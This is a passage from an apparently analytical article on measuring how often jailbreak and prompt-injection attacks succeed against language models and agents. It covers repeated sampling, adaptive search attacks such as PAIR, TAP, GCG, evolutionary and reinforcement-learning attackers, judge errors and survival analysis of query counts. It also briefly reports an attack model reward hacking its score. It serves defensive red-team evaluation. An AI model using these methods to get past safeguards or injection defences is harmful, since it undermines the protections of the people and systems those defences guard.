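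The curve was somewhat puzzling because $(1-p)^k$ falls exponentially, much faster than any power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the failure rate on each individual request did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average across requests, because attacks on easy requests succeed early and the harder ones that remain keep the average up. They proved that a power law with exponent $b$ arises when the distribution of $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ close to zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law, but its results were consistent with this explanation. The attack success rate against it rose faster than a power law, and it had no such group of very hard requests, since the program succeeded on every request within the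 budget.

For a beta distribution, the exponent is $\alpha$. An attacker who already makes many attempts per scenario against the patchy defence, where $\alpha=0.1$, must make about 1,000 times as many to halve the number of unbroken scenarios.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the spread of $p$ determines how success grows, testers could estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with the beta-binomial model. They make $n$ attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. Their preferred formula then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

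$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For the patchy defence, 78% of scenarios survive 100 attempts. Multiplying by $(1/10)^{0.1}$ predicts that 62% survive 1,000 attempts, which is an ASR of 38%. The true ASR is 37%.

The simpler alternative is to estimate $p$ separately for each request and put it into $1-(1-p)^N$, but this is inaccurate for hard requests. A request with a $p$ of 0.5% will produce no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The method then estimates $p$ as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the 159 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the beta-binomial method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage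 points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

Their measurements also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes started out less successful than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, with the same judge scoring both. Testing each attack only once would have made ADV-LLM look like the greater threat.

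The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to the set of requests, attack, target and judge used to fit them, as Feng and colleagues stress. The method also needs some successful attempts. If every attempt fails, the best fit pushes $\alpha$ to zero and the formula predicts that all future attempts will fail too. The e-mail company, whose test had no successes, would therefore learn nothing new from the method.

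Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. He ran up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models and found that the exponent kept changing. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. His model replaces the beta distribution of $p$ with a log-normal one, which has fewer extremely hard requests, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster than a fixed power law would predict. He fitted both models to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, but his own fit used 300 responses to each version, far more data than a hundred single attempts. His predictions of the share still unbroken at larger budgets were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta model on the two Qwen models.

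Other researchers had reported that the power law becomes an exponential at large budgets. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on almost every request, the average depends on the hardest one left, which follows its own exponential. In his data, the change came at larger budgets when the set of requests was larger.

Biroli's objection matters most for long extrapolations. On the smaller Qwen model, the two approaches were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and Feng and colleagues' main results extrapolate only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. But nine of their twelve predictions for 1,000 attempts were too low, as he would expect, while two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the models that proved easiest to break. A tester who uses the beta-binomial model for a very persistent attacker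 should therefore probably treat the answer as an underestimate. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of a request, which an outsider can't do to a commercial system. He also checked the structure of his model with changes to the text, but he doesn't claim that it describes attacks that learn from the target's responses.

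### When a hundred attempts are really one

All these formulas assume that each attempt is a new draw. Zhang and colleagues found that this assumption failed in part of their own experiment. One of their attacks turned each request into the same text every time, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Its hundred attempts were therefore in effect one attempt copied a hundred times. Nothing looked wrong, because every stored answer had really come from the model. They raised the temperature and reran all the experiments.

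As a check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. In their corrected experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1. A low value should prompt a closer look but doesn't prove an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same standard refusal also produces identical responses.

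When the attempts are real, testers can calculate ASR@N for every smaller budget from a single set of stored results. If $M$ attempts at a request include $s$ successes, the probability that a random selection of $N$ of them contains at least one is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

If 2 of 100 attempts succeed, a random 10 of them will include at least one success 19% of the time. Averaging this probability over all requests, for each number of attempts, gives the curve up to $M$ without a fitted distribution. The same calculation can be done with copied attempts, but the result is then no evidence about an attacker who tries again.

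The e-mail company's two protections would respond differently to repeated attacks. If its filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked e-mail achieves nothing, and the attacker has to change the wording to get another chance. The instruction to ignore commands in the mail depends on the agent's output, which varies between runs, so an e-mail that has got past the filter gets a new chance each time the agent reads it. Testers measuring ASR@k have to decide whether each new attempt is a reworded e-mail or another run of the agent on the same e-mail, and their test must use the same randomness settings as the live system.

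### Judging mistakes add up as well

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$. If $f$ is 0.1%, the judge would wrongly mark about 63% of scenarios as broken after 1,000 attempts at each, even if the defence had blocked every attempt. As with real successes, this share is lower if the errors cluster in a few scenarios.

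The opposite mistake distorts the result less. A judge that misses half of all successes halves the measured $p$. For the even defence, that would lower the measured ASR@100 from 63% to 39%.

An error rate of 0.1% is plausible. Biroli had two automated judges score the same responses from one of his models. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as harmful, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit, people agreed with only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the classifier's. These figures imply that Granite Guardian wrongly flagged nearly 4% of responses and the classifier about 0.06%. Even at 0.06%, independent errors would wrongly mark nearly half of all requests as broken within 1,000 attempts each.

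*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows that the measured success of repeated requests depends on the judge. The researchers gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A language model with written scoring criteria found one for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. Some of the answers without a refusal were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

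A language model used as a judge may also contradict itself. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked such judges for repeated verdicts and counted a jailbreak only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, although a consistent judge may still be consistently wrong. Some of their comparisons used only 10 prompts, so one changed verdict could move the result by 10 percentage points. Requiring ten matching verdicts may also exclude real but borderline successes.

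Hughes and colleagues had people review every output that their judge flagged. This removed false successes but introduced a smaller error that lowered the measured success rate. Their program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged an answer. If a reviewer later rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though it had attempts left. This made the success rate appear to level off on some models. Continuing the search after each rejected flag would avoid the problem, but a reviewer would have to be available while the test runs.

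## How does an attack learn from refusals?

In a hypothetical case, a hostile e-mail can take 1,024 forms, made up of ten two-way choices such as formal or casual and long or short. Exactly one form gets past the company's defence, and it always does. A single random guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. An attacker who guesses at random without tracking earlier guesses needs 1,024 attempts on average. Ruling out forms that have already failed would roughly halve that.

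Suppose instead that each reply also reveals whether one of the ten choices was right. Each query then halves the number of forms that could still work, so after ten queries the attacker knows which form to send. The defence is the same whether the attacker guesses once, keeps guessing blindly or uses the replies. It blocks 1,023 of the 1,024 forms, so a one-shot test on random forms would measure an ASR of about 0.1%.

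### Four steps, repeated

Real replies are rarely that clear, but programs can still learn from them. Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as a four-step loop. The program proposes one or more candidate attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising candidates, and updates whatever it uses to produce the next ones. It repeats this until an attack works or the query budget runs out.

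Their own evolutionary search keeps a database of past attempts. In each round, it gives a few of them, with their scores, to a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to improve. It groups the results by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps only the best attempt in each group. A short attempt can therefore survive even when longer ones score higher, and later versions of it may succeed. The team also tried a simpler version with one undivided database, and doubts that the choice of evolutionary method matters much.

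Reinforcement learning trains the attack model itself on the results of its attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the model gets five tries at a scenario, sees the target's output and a score after each, and is graded on its best score. After 32 sessions per scenario, the training algorithm GRPO adjusts the model's weights to favour the kinds of attack that scored above the average for those sessions. The trained model can apply what it has learned to new scenarios, whereas evolutionary search starts afresh on each one.

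Two programs from 2023, PAIR and TAP, already ran simpler loops. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR as a conversation in which an attack model keeps revising its attempt, and TAP as a tree search, which can follow several lines of revision at once. A third program from that year, GCG, changes an attack one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the target's internals to choose each change. Its usual settings allow 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues think such methods are still unreliable on language models, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

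| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR and TAP | An attack model rewords the last attempt | The target's reply, such as a refusal | PAIR continues one conversation; TAP picks branches to extend | Add the reply to what the attack model reads next |
| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites several earlier attempts | A rating of the target's response | Keep the best attempt of each type | Store the new attempts for later rounds |
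| Reinforcement learning | An attack model writes a group of attempts | A reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure | Compare each reward with the group's average | Adjust the attack model's weights |
| GCG | Swap single tokens | How likely the target is to give the wanted answer | Keep the best swap | Continue from the edited text |

### What the attacker can see

A program can score an attack using only the information it receives. At one extreme, that is just whether the attack worked. In other cases, it may also include the text of the reply, a filter's confidence score, or the target model's internal calculations.

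A confidence score helps an attacker see which blocked attempts came close to passing. Suppose a filter blocks any e-mail it rates above 0.5, and it rates one e-mail 0.98 and a reworded version 0.70. An attacker who sees only "blocked" can't tell which came closer, but one who sees the scores will keep working on the second. Nasr and colleagues gave their search both the verdict and the score when they attacked four filters protecting an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded in about 90% or more of scenarios against three of the filters and in 71% against the fourth. It is hard to say how much the scores contributed without a comparison run that withheld them.

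Often there is no such score. To keep their search from becoming random, Nasr and colleagues added a critic, a second language model that reads the agent's output, comments on it and rates the attempt from 1 to 10. Suppose the agent ignores one hostile e-mail, warns the user about another, and starts drafting the forbidden message for a third before stopping. All three attacks failed, but a critic might rate them 2, 1 and 8, so the search can build on the third. The critic has only the agent's reply to go on, so it can't help an outsider who doesn't get one.

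An attacker can still learn from a plain yes or no when some attempts succeed. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a program from researchers at the bank Capital One. It draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, and combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. An earlier program, WildTeaming, combines them at random. The new one uses a small neural network to predict which combinations will work, based on the meaning of the request and tactics, and corrects its predictions after each verdict. Over 10,000 attempts on each of three open models, it succeeded more than twice as often as random combination. This presumably works because random combinations succeed often enough to learn from and because similar combinations tend to behave alike. Neither is true in the 1,024-form example, where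 only one form succeeds and a failure reveals nothing about neighbouring forms.

Knowing how a defence works can partly make up for poor feedback. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if any action appears in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about this design, and in 95% with full details of it.

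An outsider attacking the e-mail agent would see much less. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on another reinforcement-learning attack, separates two signals. The first is the attack's success, which is visible whenever the attacker can detect that the agent carried out the injected action. The second is whether the agent also finished its user's task, which is harder to observe and is realistic mainly for a company's own testers or for an attacker with a private copy of the system. An outsider who asked for a confidential file will know if it arrives. If it doesn't, the filter may have blocked the e-mail, the agent may have ignored the instruction, or the employee may never have asked for a summary.

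### How much information is in a refusal

Information theory puts numbers on these differences. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one form among 1,024 takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a reply that halves the candidates supplies one of them. The word "blocked" supplies far less, because the attacker expected it. On the first guess, a bare verdict is worth on average

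$$\frac{1}{1024}\log_2 1024 + \frac{1023}{1024}\log_2\frac{1024}{1023} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this idea to calculate a minimum number of queries. Let $T$ be the unknown fact that the attacker needs, $Z$ what the attacker observes from one query, and $I(Z;T)$ the average number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $T$. If $T$ has $K$ equally likely values and the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending up with the wrong one, the number of queries $N$ must satisfy

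$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

With 1,024 forms and an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the numerator is 8.5. At 1 bit per reply, the attacker needs at least 9 queries, close to the 10 that halving takes. At 0.011 bits per reply, the minimum is about 760, but blind guessing takes about 3,070 queries to reach a 95% chance of success. The formula gives only a minimum, and a particular method can need far more queries.

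The formula assumes that, for any given value of $T$, the replies are independent and all follow the same distribution. Kaneko and Baldwin state this in the conference version as an extra assumption for targets with more than two values. A search attack violates it because each query depends on earlier replies. Refusals can also become more informative as the attack proceeds. If an attacker rules out failed forms until only two of the 1,024 are left, the next "blocked" gives a full bit of information.

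For yes-or-no targets, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed, the paper gives a shorter formula that allows for adaptive attackers:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}},$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single query can reveal. This cannot be right in general. If one reply settles an evenly balanced question, it supplies 1 bit and one query is enough, yet for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% the formula demands ten. It fits better when each reply is only a noisy hint and the attacker has to accumulate many of them. Predicting success is also different from achieving it, because an attacker who learns that an attack will fail still has to find one that works.

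The experiments tested a simpler prediction, that doubling the information per query halves the number of queries an attack needs. Kaneko and Baldwin tried to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak models, and recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They used seven models and varied what the attacker saw: the answer alone, or the answer with the model's written reasoning, its probabilities for each token, or both. They estimated the information in each case by training a small language model to relate what the attacker saw to whether the attack succeeded.

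The prediction is a line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. The average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97 for PAIR and GCG, which use the replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for paraphrasing that ignored them. The typical number of queries fell from about a thousand when the attacker saw only the answers to a few dozen when it also saw the reasoning. Lowering the temperature reduced the information and raised the number of queries.

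These results are good evidence that richer feedback speeds up a search, and in roughly the predicted proportion. The paper reports that none of the seven models departed significantly from −1, but its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This is probably a minor concern, since it is the smallest of several p-values for that model. The information estimates matter more to anyone using the formula to set a limit on queries. They are designed to err low, which makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high and the limit too generous. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, adds that real systems may also leak information through channels such as response times. A later paper on extracting private data, *Spore* (2026), uses the formula with a ceiling of 1.5 bits per query, which is based on empirical observations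 and is not a theoretical limit.

### When the search itself fails

A search improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what the testers want. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Their attack model was scored on how likely it made the target to print a chosen phrase. It began repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This produced a high score but revealed little about the defence. Such behaviour is called reward hacking, and it can make a defence look weaker than it is. It can also hide a real weakness by using up queries that could have helped find a genuine attack. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

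Searches also get stuck. GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and a group has $K$ attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

For groups of ten, this is 9.6% when $s$ is 1% and only 0.1% when $s$ is 0.01%. After a few successes, the attack model may just keep rewording them. Yin and colleagues found in *PISmith* that it can stop exploring before it finds a strategy that works widely. PISmith counters this with a bonus for variety and extra weight on rare successes. Against a model trained to resist injections, the average reward stayed near zero with ordinary GRPO but rose steadily with PISmith.

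PISmith still needs a first success to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used it to train an attack model directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They then made ten attempts at each of 560 test cases against each target, and all 5,600 attempts per target failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05%. When they trained the same attack model with the same algorithm on easier targets first, 69.6% of single attempts succeeded against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. At least one of ten attempts succeeded (ASR@10) in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The targets were the same in both experiments, so the earlier failures were due to how the attacker had been trained.

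Some of the test cases came from the training set, which slightly inflates the result. But on the two groups of tasks the attack model had not trained on, the ASR@10 against Terra was still 45.0% and 31.7%. The trained model also reached 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna, which it had never trained against, so training on one system's refusals can produce attacks that work on another.

The ASR@10 against Luna was 87.5% with one choice of easier target and 1.4% with another. Testers who made the second choice could have concluded that Luna was nearly secure. Checking that their search could break a weaker system would not reliably have prevented this mistake. Yin and colleagues note that an attack model can train successfully on a weak target and still fail on a strong one.

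Testers also can't easily tell when to stop an attack. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but their reinforcement-learning attack on another defence, Data Sentinel, scored poorly at first and then improved sharply once the attack model had found a few partial successes. A tester who stopped before that improvement would have recorded the attack as a failure. Results of the evolutionary search also varied widely between runs. The team ran it only once per scenario in its comparison with human attackers, and expects that several independent runs would do significantly better. If one run has a 60% chance of finding each existing weakness, it misses 40% of them on average, while three independent runs would miss about 6%. The real gain would be smaller, because runs that share an attack model and a critic probably miss some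 of the same weaknesses.

Suppose the e-mail company ran one search on each of its 200 scenarios and found nothing. If the scenarios are a random sample, then by the rule of three, the same search would break at most 1.5% of similar scenarios. If each search finds 60% of the weaknesses that exist, up to 2.5% of scenarios could be breakable. But the company doesn't know what share its search finds. For an attack model like the one that failed 5,600 times against Luna, that share would be close to zero, and finding nothing would set no useful limit on how many scenarios are breakable.

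## How many queries do search attacks need before they first succeed?

When a search attack on an AI agent succeeds, it often does so within a hundred queries. This figure comes from the automated part of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026). It excludes every scenario the search failed to break, and it is hard to compare with figures from other papers, which use very different methods to count queries.

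### Twelve defences and three automated attacks

The twelve defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the model's instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that an optimisation program has tuned to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters. MELON and Data Sentinel depend on something the attacker doesn't know. In MELON, this is the harmless request used in the agent's second run. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of an injection.

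For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work instead of trying them all. They used their evolutionary search on the eight defences they tested in AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also attacked RPO with GCG, which succeeded in 96% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the user's, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy.

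The query counts cover only the evolutionary search. The team ran it on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the office, Slack and travel suites, with a budget of 800 queries per scenario. They left out the banking suite because they considered it less realistic for today's agents. They attacked four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of the same Llama model trained to resist injections. They tested each model alone and with each of seven added defences, for a total of 32 combinations.

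The median number of queries to first success ranged from 13 to 110, and the model often mattered more than the defence. Medians ran from 13 to 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting raised the median on Gemini from 13 to 14 and left it unchanged on both Llama-based models. Because most searches levelled off long before the limit, Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in longer ones. They also expect several searches per scenario to break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate too.

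### The scenarios that never broke

If a search uses up its 800 queries without a success, the scenario is censored, meaning we don't know how many queries the attack would have needed or whether it would ever have worked. Nasr and colleagues left these scenarios out of their medians and say so in the table where the medians appear.

For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but it covers only the scenarios that the search broke, which were 47% of the total, or about 38 of the 80. The search broke half of those, 19 scenarios or 24% of the total, within about 73 queries. Because more than half of the 80 scenarios survived all 800 queries, the median over all scenarios is more than 800, over ten times the reported figure.

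Leaving out censored scenarios can make a defence seem to speed up the attack. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the search broke 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. With Prompt Sandwiching, it broke 69%, with a median of 38. Perhaps the defence stopped some of the slower attacks, which dropped out of the median. The difference could also be due to chance, since the search ran only once per scenario.

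A survival curve avoids the problem by keeping every scenario in the calculation. It shows $S(q)$, the share of scenarios still unbroken after $q$ queries. When every scenario has the same budget, this is simply 1 minus the share broken by that point. The published medians and success rates fix two points on each curve after the start:

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Reported median | Unbroken at that point | Unbroken after 800 queries | Median over all scenarios |
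|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 63% | 25% | Between 58 and 800 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 38 | 66% | 31% | Between 38 and 800 |
| MELON | 110 | 64% | 29% | Between 110 and 800 |
| PIGuard | 82 | 76% | 51% | Over 800 |
| Spotlighting | 73.5 | 76% | 53% | Over 800 |

MELON has the highest reported median of the five, yet far more scenarios broke with MELON than with Spotlighting or PIGuard.

Testers need a slightly more complicated calculation when some scenarios get a larger budget than others. The standard one is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial at different times:

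$$\hat S(q)=\prod_{q_j\le q}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of scenarios that first broke at query $q_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still unbroken and under attack just before it. Suppose the e-mail company attacks each of its 200 scenarios with up to 200 queries, and 40 break. It continues with only 80 of the remaining 160, chosen at random, and 8 of those break before query 800. Dividing the 48 broken scenarios by 200 gives 24%, but this counts the 80 abandoned scenarios as if they had survived to the end. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the unbroken share is $160/200 \times 72/80 = 72\%$, so an estimated 28% would have broken if every scenario had received the full budget of 800 queries.

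The random choice matters because the estimate treats abandoned scenarios as if they were as easy to break as the ones the staff kept. If the staff had instead abandoned the 80 scenarios that looked hardest to break, the estimate would make the defence look weaker than it is.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to agents whose users ask for help with illegal tasks. Its program, STING, invents a harmless-looking persona and breaks the task into steps. An attack model then follows that plan for up to ten messages, adjusting after each refusal. If the plan fails, STING tries another, up to a total of ten. The paper counts the plans tried up to the first success and records infinity if all ten fail.

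They also propose a single figure that keeps the censored tasks, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

$$\text{RMJD}(S_{\max})=\sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}}\Pr(\text{success by plan } s).$$

Two agents could each be breached on half of the tasks within ten plans, one always on the first plan and the other always on the tenth. Both would have an ASR@10 of 50%, but the first would score 5 and the second 0.5. A higher score means the attacker succeeds earlier. The score depends on the budget, so it is only comparable between tests with the same limit.

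### An attempt may be one prompt or ninety-six

A single "attempt" can contain many queries, as one test of recent models shows. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models from different companies called it harmful. Two of the four attacks, TAP and PAIR, are searches. The third, PAP, rewrites the request once using a persuasion technique and ignores any reply. The fourth applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates.

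| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR, on part of the request set | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones, but all these rates are per attempt, which exaggerates the gap. With the fixed disguises, an attempt is a single prompt, and six prompts per request make 46,956 attempts. With TAP, an attempt appears to be a whole search, since there are 7,826 attempts for 7,826 requests. Franco let the tree grow three levels deep, with three new prompts from each branch and at most four branches kept. If it starts from a single root, one search can submit up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts. A PAIR search could use 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel conversations, or 96 prompts.

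The fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the set. TAP succeeded on 667 requests, at least eight times as many, using up to four times as many prompts. Comparing success rates per attempt instead gives a fiftyfold difference.

About half of TAP's successes needed no adaptation, because they came at the first step, before the attack model had seen a reply. According to Franco, this was true of 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. (Those totals differ from the 393 and 685 in the main results, so the shares are approximate.) Much of TAP's advantage over the fixed disguises must therefore come from the attack model's skill at wording requests. The results for PAP support this, at least on Fable 5.1, where one persuasive rewording did almost as well as the full tree search.

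The PAIR figures probably understate what the attack can do. A single scoring model steered each search and stopped it at the first apparent success, and the five judges reviewed only the responses that model had flagged. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed 15.5% of the flagged responses, which implies that roughly 1,800 of the 4,346 searches ended on a false positive. Some of those searches would presumably have found a real jailbreak if they had continued, as in the repeated-sampling experiments of Hughes and colleagues.

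Query counts can also leave out preparation. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Capital One program, which learns which jailbreak tactics to combine using a method called a contextual bandit. With up to 150 attempts at each of 400 HarmBench requests, the program succeeded on all of them against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B.

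The limit of 150 excludes the 10,000 earlier attempts on the same model that trained the bandit on other harmful requests. Spread over the 400 test requests, the training adds 25 attempts to each. An attacker could also train the bandit on a different model, where the target's owner would see none of the training. A bandit trained on Llama 3 succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral, compared with 56.7% for one trained on Mistral.

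In 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in a paper called *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A count of the queries needed for a jailbreak can cover only the requests that PAIR broke. In the HarmBench results that Zymet and colleagues quote for comparison, PAIR broke 21.5% of requests on Llama 3 70B, so nearly four fifths of the requests have no such count.

The other figure, 256,000 queries, comes from GCG's usual 500 steps of 512 queries each. It is the planned length of the search, not a measured number of queries to first success. Hardly any of those queries produce an answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that GCG generates a single response, after it has finished improving the prompt.

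| Attack | What the researchers count | Limit per scenario or request | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues | Texts tried on the agent | 800 | Unbroken scenarios, in the medians |
| TAP, Franco | Whole searches of up to about 24 prompts | 1 | The prompts within each search |
| Bandit, Zymet and colleagues | Prompts written with a chosen tactic | 150 | 10,000 training attempts |
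| STING, Talokar and colleagues | Plans of up to ten messages | 10 | The messages within each plan |
| GCG | Candidate texts scored inside the model | 256,000 | Nothing, but almost none produce an answer |

Converting all the counts to prompts wouldn't make them comparable. The attacks had different goals, since Nasr and colleagues needed an agent to take one particular action, while Franco needed a harmful answer. The judges also differed. In AgentDojo, a program checked whether the action had happened, while one classifier scored the bandit's results and Franco required agreement among four models. A stricter judge makes the first success come later, even if the target's responses are the same.

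The feedback a search gets from the target model varies even within a study. With TAP and PAP, Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 9%. An empty response gives a search almost no information to guide its next attempt. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5, so most of the difference in its success rate between the two models disappears. Franco also used a newer attack model on Fable 5.1 than on the other two models, and acknowledges that this makes the size of any difference uncertain.

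PAIR also runs eight conversations in parallel, which gives it eight chances to begin well, while Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario. In their reinforcement-learning attack, the attack model also received the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. That probably saved many queries, but query counts don't reflect this help.

### Eight hundred attempts without learning

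Nasr and colleagues compare their search, which used up to 800 queries per scenario, with a single try of AgentDojo's own template. The search makes more attempts, varies the wording and learns from the results, and the comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

The query counts don't show whether the attacker learned from failed attempts either. A blind attacker with a 1% chance of success on every attempt would need a median of 69 attempts to first succeed, and would break 87% of scenarios within 200. At a 5% chance, the median would be 14. These medians are close to the reported 58 for GPT-5 Mini and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, so an attacker who learned nothing could have produced similar results. Blind repetition also slows down once the easy scenarios have broken, so the levelling-off after 100 to 200 queries doesn't prove learning.

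The missing control is a blind attacker that uses the same attack model, scenarios, judge and 800 queries, but writes each attempt without seeing earlier ones or their scores. The gap between its survival curve and the search's would measure how much learning from earlier attempts helps. Sending one fixed text 800 times would then separate the effect of varying the text from the effect of repetition.

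The comparison of the Capital One program with random combination is a control of this kind, since both had 10,000 attempts and used the same attack model and judge. Zymet and colleagues trained two versions of the bandit, a cautious one that kept exploring and an aggressive one that concentrated on whatever had worked. On Llama 3 70B the results were:

| | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
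|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 10,000 | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |

With the aggressive bandit, learning increased the number of successful attempts fivefold, but the number of different requests broken by only about 20%. The bandit could choose the harmful request as well as the tactic, and it partly learned which requests the model refuses less often. This helps an attacker who will take any harmful answer, but not an outsider who wants one particular file from the e-mail agent. The test with 150 attempts fixed the request, but its results don't include a random attacker with the same number of attempts for comparison.

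Beyer and colleagues separated learning from repetition more directly, on four small open models and 100 HarmBench requests. They ran five existing attacks, saved the prompt that each had reached after every step, and later drew many responses from each saved prompt. This let them vary the number of steps and the number of tries independently. With GCG, the attack success rates over requests were:

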